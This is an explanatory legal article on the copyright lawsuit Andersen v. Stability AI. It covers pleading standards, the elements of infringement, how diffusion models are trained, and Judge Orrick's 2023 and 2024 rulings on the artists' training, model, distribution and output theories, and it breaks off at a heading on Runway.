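# Pleading Copyright Infringement Against AI Models: Andersen v. Stability AI and the Rulings That Followed

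## What a copyright complaint must allege, and where an AI model may copy

Three visual artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed the copyright lawsuit *Andersen v. Stability AI* on 13 January 2023 in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. The defendants make or run image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions (prompts). Stability AI released the generator at the centre of the case, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. DeviantArt, an online community for artists, built a paid product on it, and Midjourney sells a generator that the artists believe also relied on it. The artists alleged that Stability copied billions of images from the internet to train its software, and that the images remain inside the software as "compressed copies", making the generator itself an infringing work. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the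 case in October 2023 and let a rewritten version go forward in August 2024. Courts in the United States, Germany and England have since faced versions of the same argument about other models.

In both orders, Orrick decided only whether the artists had alleged enough for their case to continue. That depends on general copyright law and on how developers build AI models.

### The pleading standard

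A civil case in US federal court begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states what happened and why the law provides a remedy. Before the parties have gathered evidence, the defendant may file a motion to dismiss under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, arguing, in effect, that the plaintiff would lose even if every fact alleged in the complaint were true.

The modern pleading standard comes from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers claimed that regional carriers had agreed not to compete, but they alleged little more than that the carriers had behaved alike, which each might have done for its own reasons. The Court held that a complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face". *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) confirmed that the rule covers all civil cases and that plausibility requires "more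 than a sheer possibility" of unlawful conduct.

Orrick applied both decisions in the first of the two orders, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2023). The judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and draws reasonable inferences from them in the plaintiff's favour, but need not accept bare conclusions. For example, "Stability infringed my copyright" is a conclusion, while "Stability downloaded the image at this address and used it to train this version of its software" is a factual allegation. A judge who dismisses a claim should ordinarily let the plaintiff amend the complaint, unless no further facts could repair it.

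A plaintiff who survives the motion to dismiss has therefore not yet proved anything. Stability denied the artists' account of its software but accepted that the court could not decide at that stage whether the account was true. That question is decided after discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence), either at summary judgment, where the judge rules on points that need no trial, or at trial. Fair use, which excuses some unlicensed copying, usually waits until then as well. Courts assess it by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Williams notes in *AI and Artists’ IP* that fair use is an affirmative defence, meaning that the defendant raises it in answer to a claim of infringement. A complaint about AI training may thus be well pleaded even if the copying later turns out to be lawful.

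### The elements of infringement

To prove copyright infringement, a plaintiff must show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected aspects of the work. The Ninth Circuit restated these elements in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over whether Led Zeppelin had taken the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus", a song by the guitarist Randy Wolfe. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states, and its rulings bind the California courts where many of the AI cases are pending.

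Copyright arises as soon as an author fixes a work, but section 411 of the Copyright Act generally bars a lawsuit over a "United States work" (broadly, one first published in the United States) until the owner has applied to register it and the Copyright Office has acted on the application. In *Andersen*, McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their images, so their counsel dropped their copyright claims, and Andersen could sue only over the sixteen collections she had registered.

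The copying element has two parts, and lawyers often use the phrase "substantial similarity" for both. The Ninth Circuit distinguished them in *Skidmore*.

The plaintiff must first prove copying in fact, meaning that the defendant actually copied the work, because someone who creates the same thing independently does not infringe, however close the match. Direct evidence, such as a witness or an admission, is enough. Without it, a plaintiff may show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share similarities that coincidence or a common source would not readily explain. Because these similarities serve only as evidence of copying, they can include features that copyright does not protect. For example, an odd mistake that appears in two maps is evidence of copying whether or not copyright protects the mistake.

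The second part is unlawful appropriation, where similarity measures how much the defendant took. Copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas, facts or stock elements, so a defendant who copied only those does not infringe. The *Skidmore* jury found that two members of Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus", but the claim failed because the jury also found that the original elements of "Taurus" were not similar enough to "Stairway to Heaven".

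The Ninth Circuit uses two tests to decide whether works are substantially similar, and a plaintiff must satisfy both. The extrinsic test objectively compares specific expressive elements after the court filters out the unprotectable ones. Expert witnesses may help, and a judge can sometimes decide this test without a jury. The intrinsic test depends on how an ordinary reasonable observer would see the two works, without expert help. The jury decides it, or the judge does in a trial without a jury.

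In 2020, *Skidmore* also ended the Ninth Circuit's "inverse ratio rule", under which stronger proof of access lowered the degree of similarity a plaintiff needed to show. The rule would have helped plaintiffs in AI cases, because a developer that trained on a work had as much access to it as anyone could have.

The two-part test may soon change. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a photographer sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D, who had traced a copy of his portrait of Miles Davis to plan a tattoo. The jury found the tattoo not substantially similar to the photograph. Three appeal judges affirmed in January 2026 on the intrinsic test alone, but two of them wrote separately that this test is flawed and leaves juries without legal standards. In June the Ninth Circuit vacated the decision and ordered a rehearing en banc, before a larger panel that can overrule the court's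 own precedents. According to IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), the argument took place a few days before 7 October, and some judges are concerned that the present framework puts copyright owners at a disadvantage. The concern is understandable, because a defendant can win early on the extrinsic test, while a plaintiff who passes it must usually still persuade a jury. At the argument the photographer's counsel urged the court to abandon the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. Both tests bind the district courts until the larger panel rules.

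Claims against AI developers depend a good deal on the difference between using similarity to prove copying and using it to show infringement. If a developer's own records or a public dataset show that it downloaded a picture, the plaintiff has direct evidence of copying and doesn't need to point to any resemblance. Whether the plaintiff must still show substantial similarity in anything else they claim infringes, such as the trained model or a generated picture, is a harder question. The parties in *Andersen* disputed it in their arguments about *Range Road*, a 2012 music case.

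### The exclusive rights, "copies" and "derivative works"

Infringement always means infringement of a particular right. Section 106 of the Copyright Act, as published in *Title 17—Copyrights* on govinfo, the federal government's publications site, lists the copyright owner's rights. Three matter most here: to reproduce the work in copies, to prepare derivative works based on it, and to distribute copies to the public by sale, gift, rental or lending. (Copyright owners of pictures also have a right of public display.) A person can infringe one of these rights without infringing the others. The House committee that reported the 1976 Act gave the example of a printer who reproduces copies without selling them and a retailer who sells copies without having made any; both infringe. The committee's notes, which courts often consult, appear beneath section 106 on govinfo.

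Under section 101, "copies" are material objects in which a work is fixed by any method, old or new. People must be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from the object, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A work is fixed when its embodiment is stable enough to allow this for "more than transitory duration".

The Ninth Circuit recounted in *Skidmore* how that wording came to be so broad. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls used in player pianos were not copies of the music on them, because copyright covered only copying in "intelligible notation". Justice Holmes thought that anything that mechanically reproduces the sounds ought to count. Congress adopted his view the following year, and the present definition covers objects that people cannot read unaided. A JPEG file is also a string of numbers, and nobody doubts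 that it can be a copy of a photograph. So an AI model's numerical form does not by itself defeat the claim that it holds copies. But the statute requires that the object contain the work itself, not just general information about it, and that someone can get the work out again.

The Act defines a "derivative work" as one "based upon" existing works. Translations, film versions, art reproductions and abridgments all count, as does anything else that has "recast, transformed, or adapted" an earlier work. The House committee wrote that, to infringe, the later work "must incorporate a portion of the copyrighted work in some form". A detailed commentary on a book or a piece of music inspired by a novel would not normally infringe. This reading is narrower than the phrase "based upon" alone, which could cover nearly anything that owes something to an earlier work, including an AI model trained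 on images. The Ninth Circuit has read the phrase similarly to the committee since *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984). By the committee's account, the adaptation right is wider than the reproduction right in one respect, since a person can infringe it without fixing anything, for example by improvising a performance.

### How a diffusion model learns from images

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn random noise into pictures. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025) gives the example of a tiny model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. It might begin as a guess, sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000, and after training on past figures become sales = 50 × advertising +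 7,500. Training used the past figures to change two numbers, but the formula does not list those figures.

Training an image model follows the same pattern at a far larger scale. The developer begins with a list. The LAION datasets, which Stability used, contain web addresses and captions for up to five billion images, and no image files. A program visits the addresses and downloads the pictures. Stable Diffusion then passes each picture through a separate network that shrinks it. In the first versions, a square picture 512 pixels wide, with three colour values for each pixel, goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a forty-eighth of the size. (This shrinking happens to each picture on its way into training, and the result is a different thing from the "compressed copies" that the artists say stay in the finished model.)

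Next the program adds noise, random values like the static on an untuned television. If x is the shrunken picture and ε is the noise, the noisy version is

x_t = a_t · x + b_t · ε

where t is the noise level. As t rises, a_t falls towards zero and b_t rises towards one, so that at a low level the picture is merely grainy and at the highest level almost nothing of it is left. The network receives x_t, the level t and the caption, and has to estimate ε. Because the program added the noise itself, it knows the right answer. It computes the error, the average squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, and nudges all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then moves to another picture at another noise level, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A network that can tell which part of a grainy image is noise can also tell, by subtraction,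 what the clean image should look like.

When training ends, the developer keeps the weights and no longer needs the pictures. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes a portion, and repeats the process for dozens of steps. The user's prompt takes the place of the training caption. The resulting image depends on the weights, the prompt and the random starting point.

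Developers generally want a model to learn patterns that apply to new cases, and the Copyright Office describes that as the aim of training, but the procedure does not guarantee it. A formula with two adjustable numbers cannot store a hundred sales figures, while a network with hundreds of millions of weights can store much more. If the same picture appears many times in the dataset, the program repeatedly adjusts the weights towards it. Researchers have recovered some training images memorised in this way from finished models, and the frequency of such memorisation has become one of the main factual disputes in the litigation.

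### One comic strip and four theories of infringement

Suppose a cartoonist draws a four-panel strip in which a nervous dog attends a job interview. She registers it as part of a collection of her work and posts it on her website. A dataset like LAION's then includes the strip's web address, along with the caption "dog job interview comic" and her name.

A developer's program visits the address and saves the file. The saved file is a copy of the strip under section 101, because a computer can display the strip from it for as long as the disk lasts, and the right at issue is reproduction. This is the training theory. The cartoonist must allege facts making it plausible that her registered strip was in the dataset and that the defendant did the downloading or the training. The second allegation is hard to make if the defendant only runs a website on top of someone else's model. She does not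 need to allege that the generator produces anything resembling the strip. The Copyright Office considers that building a training dataset out of copyrighted works will "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", a passage highlighted in the law firm Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025). Most commenters on the point agreed or did not dispute it, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025). The Office's views do not bind judges, but there is little disagreement on this step, and the main dispute is over fair use.

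The developer makes more copies during training by moving the dataset to faster storage and loading pictures into memory in batches. The Copyright Office counts both as reproduction, but a batch may not stay in memory long enough to count as a copy. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit treated software loaded into a computer's working memory as a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that data that passed through a buffer in little over a second was not fixed, and so not a copy. This question matters less to a plaintiff who can point to the downloaded file.

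Under the model theory, the finished weights stored on the developer's server infringe the copyright in the strip. The cartoonist can allege that the weights are a copy, which engages the reproduction right, if she has plausible facts that someone can get the strip, or a substantial part of it, back out of them. Or she can allege that they are a derivative work, which engages the adaptation right, if she has plausible facts that they incorporate some of its expression. The developer will reply that the weights retain only a general impression of dogs, offices and speech balloons, which are ideas and conventions that no cartoonist owns. The theory matters a great deal because section 503 of the Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies. If only the training theory succeeds, the most obvious infringing copies are the files in the dataset, but if the model theory succeeds,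 the product itself is an infringing copy.

Some developers keep their weights private, while others publish them for anyone to download, as Stability did with Stable Diffusion. On the distribution theory, publishing the weights also distributes the strip to the public, which infringes the distribution right. This theory depends on the previous one, because someone who passes on weights that do not contain the strip has not distributed it. It also requires a transfer of some kind. A company that lets customers type prompts into its website keeps the weights on its own servers. Orrick found in 2023 that the artists had not explained how DeviantArt, which offered access this way, was distributing Stable Diffusion to anyone.

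Finally, a user types the cartoonist's name and "dog at a job interview", and the model produces a picture. Under the output theory, this picture infringes as a reproduction or a derivative work. The claim depends mainly on comparing the picture with her work. If the picture shows her dog, with the same face, pose and joke in the same sequence of panels, a court can apply the extrinsic test as usual. It sets aside the idea of a dog at an interview and the four-panel format, then compares the drawing, dialogue and arrangement. If the picture has her wobbly line and muted colours but shows a different animal in a different scene, she is complaining about style, which copyright does not protect as such. The artists in *Andersen* tried to avoid the comparison by arguing that every output is a derivative work because it comes from a model trained on copied images.

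A court may also have to decide who made the picture, since the user chose the prompt but the company supplied and ran the model. If it finds that the user did the copying, the cartoonist can pursue the company only for secondary liability, meaning responsibility for someone else's infringement, and she must first identify an infringement by the user.

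## Andersen v. Stability AI, October 2023: why most claims were dismissed

The artists brought all four theories in one complaint, mostly against every defendant and without separating what each company had done. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023), issued on 30 October, Orrick found the complaint "defective in numerous respects". He let Andersen proceed with her claim that Stability directly infringed her registered copyrights by copying her work to train Stable Diffusion. He also declined, for the time being, to dismiss the artists' request for a court declaration, although his closing summary names only Andersen's claim as surviving. He gave the artists leave to amend nearly everything else.

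### Who sued, and over which works

Andersen draws the comic strip *Sarah's Scribbles*, McKernan paints in watercolour and gouache, and Ortiz illustrates for films, television and games. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), they sued two Stability companies, DeviantArt and Midjourney on behalf of themselves and a proposed class of everyone in the United States who owned copyright in a work used to train the companies' products. One count accused all the defendants of direct infringement, and another accused them all of vicarious infringement, a form of secondary liability. The remaining counts concerned the removal of copyright notices, the use of the artists' names, unfair competition, and DeviantArt's terms of service.

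The artists themselves described a different role for each company. They alleged that Stability paid LAION, a German nonprofit, to assemble a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images, then trained Stable Diffusion on the images. DeviantArt's product, DreamUp, ran on the finished model. The artists were less specific about Midjourney, which they believed used Stable Diffusion in some versions of its generator and had also trained on some of the same images. Orrick told them to stop grouping the companies together as "defendants" and to name the company responsible for each act.

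All the defendants first raised the issue of copyright registration. McKernan alleged that more than thirty of their works were in the training data, and Ortiz alleged at least twelve, but neither had registered any. Stability AI's *Motion to Dismiss* (2023) added that the two artists could not fix this by registering later, because the statute requires registration before a lawsuit begins. The artists did not contest the point, and Orrick dismissed their copyright claims with prejudice, which ordinarily means that a plaintiff cannot bring them again. Both stayed in the case on their other claims. Andersen alleged that the training data held more than two hundred of her works, but she could sue only over the sixteen collections she had registered.

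### Why Andersen did not have to list her works

A registered collection can contain many separate drawings. The defendants argued that Andersen had to identify which drawings, from which collections, were in the LAION datasets. She had not done so. Her complaint linked to the results of a search for her name on Have I Been Trained, a website that lets people search the training data, and she attested that some of her registered works appeared there. The defendants replied that the results page showed hundreds of images with no indication of who had made them.

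Because LAION had scraped five billion images, Orrick found it plausible that the datasets included all of Andersen's works that were online and in a registered collection. The search results supported that inference, and the defendants could test it in discovery.

He had sounded more doubtful at the hearing on 19 July. According to RightsTech's *Early Setback for Artists in Lawsuit Over Generative AI* (2023), he said it "seems implausible" that the artists' particular works had played a significant part in building the model, given the five billion others. The remark can be reconciled with the ruling because the training theory depends only on whether the works were downloaded. Downloading more images makes it more likely that a given online drawing is among them, though it probably reduces that drawing's influence on the finished model.

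The defendants relied on two earlier cases from the same federal court. In *Bespaq v. Haoshen Trading* (2005), the plaintiff had registered a catalogue with pictures of miniature furniture but had not said which of the earlier works in it the defendant had infringed. The judge dismissed the claim with leave to amend. *Cutler v. Enzymes* (2009) concerned only three books, and the plaintiff asserted ownership but gave no specific facts about the published work or its infringement. Orrick distinguished both cases by the scale of the copying. A furniture dealer who believes that a rival has copied its catalogue can compare the two and identify the copied pictures. Andersen could not inspect Stability's servers, and she alleged that Stability had taken whatever the list linked to without selecting particular works.

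The artists had offered a closer precedent in their brief opposing DeviantArt's motion, which Justia published as *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* (2023). In *Perfect 10 v. Cybernet Ventures* (2001), the plaintiff alleged that the defendant's websites held hundreds or even thousands of infringing photographs. The court held that making the plaintiff list every example would defeat the federal rule, which requires only a short and plain statement of the claim. Orrick did not cite the case, but his reasoning is similar.

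This approach to pleading helps plaintiffs a great deal, but it may not work as well in other cases. LAION publishes its datasets, so Andersen could search one before she sued. A plaintiff facing a developer that keeps its data secret would have to rely on the dataset's size alone, and that argument weakens as the dataset gets smaller or more selective. The approach also covers only what went into training. Orrick never suggested that the size of the dataset excused the artists from identifying an infringing output.

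Stability challenged the direct infringement count only as it applied to unregistered works and to outputs. It did not dispute that the artists' allegations about the downloading of training images, if true, were enough to state a claim for infringement. Orrick therefore refused to dismiss that count against Stability, and he did not have to decide a contested point about training.

DeviantArt and Midjourney won dismissal of the direct infringement claims against them. The artists alleged that about 3.3 million images in one LAION dataset came from DeviantArt's site. But this meant that someone else had copied from the site, and Judge Orrick found no facts suggesting that DeviantArt had helped with the scraping. Against Midjourney, the artists cited an interview in which its founder, David Holz, said that the company used published open datasets and called its own "a big scrape of the internet".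 Orrick found this insufficient without facts about what training Midjourney had done. He asked the artists to clarify whether they were suing over Midjourney's use of Stable Diffusion, its own training, or both.

### Two accounts of the compressed copies

The model and distribution theories depended on what the artists meant by "compressed copies", and they had described them in two ways.

In some passages, the *Class Action Complaint* describes the copies as if they were ordinary files. It alleges that Stability "embedded and stored" them in Stable Diffusion, and it compares having the model to having a directory of billions of JPEG files. Elsewhere, the artists wrote that a diffusion model uses "statistical and mathematical methods" to work out how to reconstruct each training image from noise and to store the sequence of steps. They also called the model a form of lossy compression, which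 saves space in MP3 and JPEG files by discarding minor detail.

These two accounts can both be true. The artists could have argued that a program can rebuild training images from a model's weights, as it rebuilds a picture from the numbers in a JPEG file. But they would then have needed facts showing that someone could rebuild particular images from the weights, and the complaint had few. It asserted that the products could at any time output a copy of any training image, and supported this with a diagram from a research paper in which a model recreated a spiral. A model's ability to redraw a spiral after training on spirals may be weak evidence about a model trained on billions of different pictures.

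The complaint also misdescribed the technology. A diffusion model has one set of weights for all its training pictures and does not record a separate series of steps for each. The artists also wrote as if the shrunken versions of pictures that Stable Diffusion makes during training ("latent images") stayed in the finished model for later use. Orrick did not correct these errors, but they still hurt the artists because the defendants could quote passages of the complaint that contradicted each other.

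The defendants argued that five billion images could not fit inside a working program, an objection that Judge Orrick noted but did not decide. They also argued that the artists themselves had described equations that capture concepts from pictures, which differs from copying the pictures. Stability said in its motion that the model stores no images and that training refines millions of parameters that together define what things look like.

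Orrick agreed only that the complaint was unclear, and in the October order he told the artists how to fix it. If they meant that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies, they had to define the term and give plausible supporting facts. If they meant that it contains mathematical methods that can reconstruct training images, in whole or in part, to make new pictures, they had to say so clearly and give facts to support it. By inviting them to plead this second theory, he left open whether storage in mathematical form can fall within the Copyright Act.

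The judge also suggested where the artists might look for facts. Stable Diffusion was at least partly open source, and he wanted to know what they could and could not learn from the code. At the hearing, the artists had said they needed information that Stability had not released. Stability answered that the only files that might not be public were "weight files", and that these had no bearing on whether the model contained compressed copies. This is a strange answer, because anything the model retained from a picture would have to be in its weights. The artists had alleged that anyone could download the model for free, so they were in a better position to investigate than most plaintiffs before discovery.

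Orrick also wrote that if the artists could plausibly allege that users could make new works by referring to Andersen's works by name, the inferences about how much of her protected content remained in the model "might be stronger". An output image can thus be evidence of what the model contains, whether or not the plaintiff also sues over that image.

Even if the artists had clearly described the copies, their claim against DeviantArt would have fallen short because they had not explained how it distributed the model to anyone. They quoted DeviantArt's chief executive as saying that the company chose the program because the company could modify it, but they did not say what the modifications were or why running DreamUp would copy anything held in the model. Orrick also questioned whether DeviantArt or Midjourney could be liable if the model held only instructions for making pictures that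 include a few elements of a training image.

The artists also argued in their brief that the model is a derivative work because Stability had "transformed" their works into another work by storing compressed copies of them, and that DreamUp, which incorporates the model, was therefore a derivative work too. Orrick rejected this in one sentence in footnote 7, holding that it "fails for the same reasons". The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Significant roadblocks for plaintiffs in generative artificial intelligence lawsuit*, read the order as showing scepticism that a model could be a derivative work. The footnote supports less than that, because the argument failed on its assumption that the model contained copies, which the artists had not adequately pleaded. Orrick did not say what would follow if they repaired the pleading.

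### The claim that every output is a derivative work

The artists claimed that every picture the generator produced infringed, rather than suing over particular ones. They alleged that Stability copied the training images whole and that the model keeps them in latent form. When a user types a prompt, they said, the program uses the words to select latent images with matching captions and blends them, with no other visual information. They argued that every output therefore derives entirely from copies of copyrighted images and is "necessarily a derivative work". They called the generator a "21st-century collage tool".

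In paragraph 93 of the same complaint, the artists conceded that, in general, no output was "likely to be a close match" for any one training image. This gave the defendants their best argument, though the artists seem to have thought it harmless, since a blend of many pictures will not look exactly like any one of them. Within weeks of the filing, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) pointed to the concession and noted that the artists had not identified any infringing work.

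Stability argued that a claim of infringement by outputs requires substantial similarity, that the artists had not produced a single infringing picture, and that paragraph 93 amounted to admitting that they never could. It added in a footnote that the court should disregard any matching output the artists later alleged, because a party may not amend a complaint to directly contradict its earlier allegations. Stability overstated the concession, since the artists had written "in general" and "likely", and both allow for a rare close match.

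The artists gave two answers. One was that paragraph 93 concerned single images, and that a court could still infer substantial similarity between an output and the group of pictures blended into it. This argument is hard to apply because copyright belongs to particular works, and an output that slightly resembles a thousand drawings may take protected expression from none of them.

They also argued that they did not need to show similarity at all, relying on *Range Road Music v. East Coast Foods* (2012). According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Range Road Music, Inc. v. East Coast Foods, Inc* (2012), ASCAP, which licenses public performances of music, sent an investigator to Roscoe's House of Chicken and Waffles in Long Beach, where he heard eight songs, some live and some from a compact disc. The restaurant's owners did not contest his declaration. The trial judge granted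 the music companies summary judgment and $4,500 in damages per song, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Range Road Music, Inc. v. East Coast Foods, Inc* (2012). On appeal, the owners objected that nobody had shown substantial similarity between the songs performed and the songs the companies owned. The Ninth Circuit called such a showing "irrelevant" where there was evidence of direct copying.

The artists argued that Stability had directly copied their images in full, so similarity was irrelevant in their case too. They also cited *ITC Textile v. Wal-Mart* (2015), in which a Los Angeles federal court held that differences in the final product do not excuse direct copying.

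Orrick rejected the theory as pleaded for several reasons. In *Range Road*, someone had observed the wholesale copying and performance, whereas the artists still needed to clarify their account of compressed copies and of what DeviantArt did with them. He also thought it "simply not plausible" that every training image was copyrighted, or that every picture made by a DeviantArt user drew on copyrighted ones. Even if the artists clarified the theory and limited it to outputs that drew on copyrighted images, he was "not convinced" that such claims could survive without allegations of something like substantial similarity.

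Judge Orrick relied partly on cases the artists themselves had cited, which he read as requiring that the later work resemble the original or contain its protected elements. In *Jarvis v. K2* (2007), a company had cut up a photographer's pictures and combined them with other images in collage advertisements. The Ninth Circuit found the advertisements derivative, but it described the photographs in them as "still recognizable". In *ITC Textile*, the court was discussing designs that the defendants had modified "slightly".

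He cited two other cases for the same point. In the Ninth Circuit's *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), the writer of the musical play *Lokey from Maldemar* claimed that the film *E.T.* infringed it. The court held that a work is derivative only if it has "substantially copied" the earlier one. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which concerned Google's scanning of library books to make them searchable, the Second Circuit wrote that derivative works are ordinarily those that "re-present the protected aspects of the original work".

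The artists' reliance on *Range Road* is weak. The investigator in that case heard the copyrighted songs themselves in the restaurant, so once the music companies had proved the performances, no comparison was needed. In *Andersen*, the wholesale copy was the file that Stability downloaded, and the artists wanted to use it to prove that a different image, the one generated later, infringed. Under the distinction the Ninth Circuit drew in *Skidmore*, direct proof that a defendant copied a work establishes copying in fact, but it establishes unlawful appropriation only for the thing that contains the copied expression.

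Suppose a developer trains a model on the cartoonist's strip about the nervous dog, and a user then asks for a lighthouse at dusk. Under the artists' theory that every output derives from all the training images, the resulting picture would infringe her strip and billions of other works. The artists could reply that the program blends only images whose captions match the prompt, which would exclude the strip. But they would then have to identify which images went into which output, and they had not tried to.

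The artists had some room to argue that a derivative work need not be similar to the original, because the statute defines it as one "based upon" another work and does not mention similarity. The writer in *Litchfield* also had no admitted copying to rely on, so the Ninth Circuit was not considering a defendant that had used the whole work as raw material. But the court's reading of "derivative work" did not depend on how the defendant obtained the original. If the artists lost this point, they would still have a claim, because their training theory already covers the wholesale copying.

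Orrick did not finally decide the matter. Reuters' *US judge finds flaws in artists' lawsuit against AI companies* reported that he had called the output claim not plausible "at the moment" at the July hearing. In the order he wrote that the defendants had made "a strong case" for dismissing it without leave to amend, but he gave leave because the artists had alleged elsewhere that some outputs could pass as an artist's own work. Cleary Gottlieb reported him as saying that plaintiffs must still show substantial similarity, which is firmer than his "not convinced". That November, another judge of the same court used some of the same precedents in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about a text model.

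### Vicarious liability and the remaining claims

A plaintiff alleging vicarious infringement must show that someone else infringed directly, that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct, and that the defendant had a direct financial interest in that conduct. The court dismissed these claims against DeviantArt and Midjourney because the artists had not adequately alleged any direct infringement in connection with them.

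The plaintiffs had adequately pleaded direct infringement against Stability, but that claim concerned Stability's own copying, and vicarious liability requires infringement by someone else. The obvious candidates were users of DreamStudio, Stability's paid website. Whether they infringed depended on the allegation that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of the training images, which the complaint had not adequately explained. Judge Orrick therefore dismissed the vicarious infringement claim too, with leave to amend.

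In their *Class Action Complaint*, the artists also alleged that "Imposters" typed artists' names into the generators and sold the results, or "Fakes", on sites such as ArtStation and Kickstarter. This theory is more conventional because it identifies a person who makes a picture and a company that profits. But the artists did not allege that anyone had made a fake from Andersen's work, and hers were the only copyrights left in the case. The theory was also hard to reconcile with paragraph 93. In their briefs, the artists seemed to move away from it and rely on the claim that every output infringes, which had the problems Orrick had already described.

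The same concession weakened the artists' claim that the companies had exploited their names. Orrick asked how typing a name could harm an artist's goodwill if the resulting pictures were unlikely to match the artist's work. The artists also gave no facts showing that any defendant had used any of their three names in advertising. The claim over copyright notices failed because the artists had not said what information their online images carried or which company had removed it. Federal copyright law displaced the unfair competition claim to the extent that it rested on copyright infringement. The contract claim failed because the artists had not identified a term of service that DeviantArt itself had broken.

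Orrick gave the artists thirty days to amend their complaint. He warned that next time he would expect more detail about each defendant and be less generous with leave to amend. The artists filed their *First Amended Complaint* (2023) on 29 November (The Fashion Law, *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*), the last day he had allowed.

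## Andersen v. Stability AI, August 2024: why the compressed-copies claims survived

The artists expanded their complaint from seven claims in 46 pages to 17 claims in 96 and removed the word "collage", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Artist Sarah Anderson files First Amended Complaint in copyright suit* (2023). On 12 August 2024, Orrick let the copyright infringement claims proceed against all four defendants, including one the artists had just added, and dismissed the claims about copyright notices with prejudice (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, 2024).

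### What the artists added

Seven artists joined the original three: Grzegorz Rutkowski, Gregory Manchess, Gerald Brom, Jingna Zhang, Julia Kaye, Adam Ellis and Hawke Southworth. Several brought registered copyrights, which the plaintiffs badly needed because the October order had left only Andersen's. Six of the ten plaintiffs had registered works before the lawsuit began. Ortiz registered some of her works after it began and sued only the new defendant for infringement, presumably because her registrations came before the claim against it. In Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant Runway AI, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the artists' lawyers counted 121 of their clients' images in LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion images, and said that registrations covered 84 of them.

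Judge Orrick noted that the artists should have asked permission before adding plaintiffs and claims, but he considered the additions because he would have given permission.

The new defendant, Runway AI, is a New York company. The artists alleged that it had worked with Stability on Stable Diffusion, trained version 1.5 on LAION-5B in 2022, published that version for anyone to download, and sold an online image generator, AI Magic Tools, that ran on it.

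Most of the other new material answered Orrick's demand for facts about the "compressed copies". The *First Amended Complaint* quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, who said on a podcast in September 2022 that 100,000 gigabytes of images had gone into a two-gigabyte file that "can recreate any of those". It collected seven such statements by Mostaque or the company, including Stability's launch announcement. The figures varied, but "compress" or a similar word kept recurring.

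Mostaque's remark cannot be literally true. In another interview he put the number of images at two billion. A two-gigabyte file holds about two billion bytes, or one byte per image, while even the shrunken version of a single picture has 16,384 numbers. The file could still retain a few images closely and almost nothing of the rest. Runway's lawyers wrote that the claimed compression would "strain credulity", but an executive's description of his own product is still useful to a plaintiff at the pleading stage.

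The artists also cited researchers. François Chollet, then at Google, had compared machine-learning models to databases that allow "retrieval and interpolation" of their data. Yaodong Yu and colleagues had written in November 2023 that large image models probably only compress data and interpolate between data points. These statements don't prove much about individual pictures, since the two-number sales formula also compresses its data and nobody can recover the figures from it. Two other papers bear more directly on the claim. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had recovered near-identical copies of some training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Ryan Webster had found copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and in version 4 of Midjourney's model.

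A fourth paper, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, concerned style. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "artwork from" each of 70 named artists, then gave the pictures to a CLIP model, a separate network that scores how well a picture matches text. The CLIP model matched 81% of the pictures to the artist named in the prompt.

The artists ran a similar test. They typed "chef" and "teacher" into the Stability, Runway and Midjourney products, first alone and then with an artist's name in front, so that any difference in the images would come from the name. Stability's DreamStudio returned an error for the names Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz, which the artists believed Stability had blocked because of the lawsuit.

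Some of the results are better evidence than others. The artists described the "sarah andersen chef" pictures from Runway as obvious variations on the main character of Andersen's comic, a young woman with dark hair, large eyes and a striped shirt. Copyright can protect a character drawn in that much detail. Two of the pictures also had comic panels. The "gerald brom" chefs were gothic, and one was serving a shrunken skull, which is closer to a theme than to anything Brom could own. The "jingna zhang" chefs were Asian because many of the people Zhang photographs are, and the artists themselves called this incidental to her work.

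The artists also fed their own pictures into the products as image prompts. Runway's Image Variation feature converts a picture into a list of numbers describing its content (a CLIP embedding) and generates new pictures from them. The artists argued that because none of the original pixels pass through, any resemblance must come from copies stored in the model. Runway compared this to accusing a photocopier of infringement. The artists' inference is weak, because a model given a good enough description of a picture would produce something like it even if it had never trained on that picture.

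### Runway and the model theory

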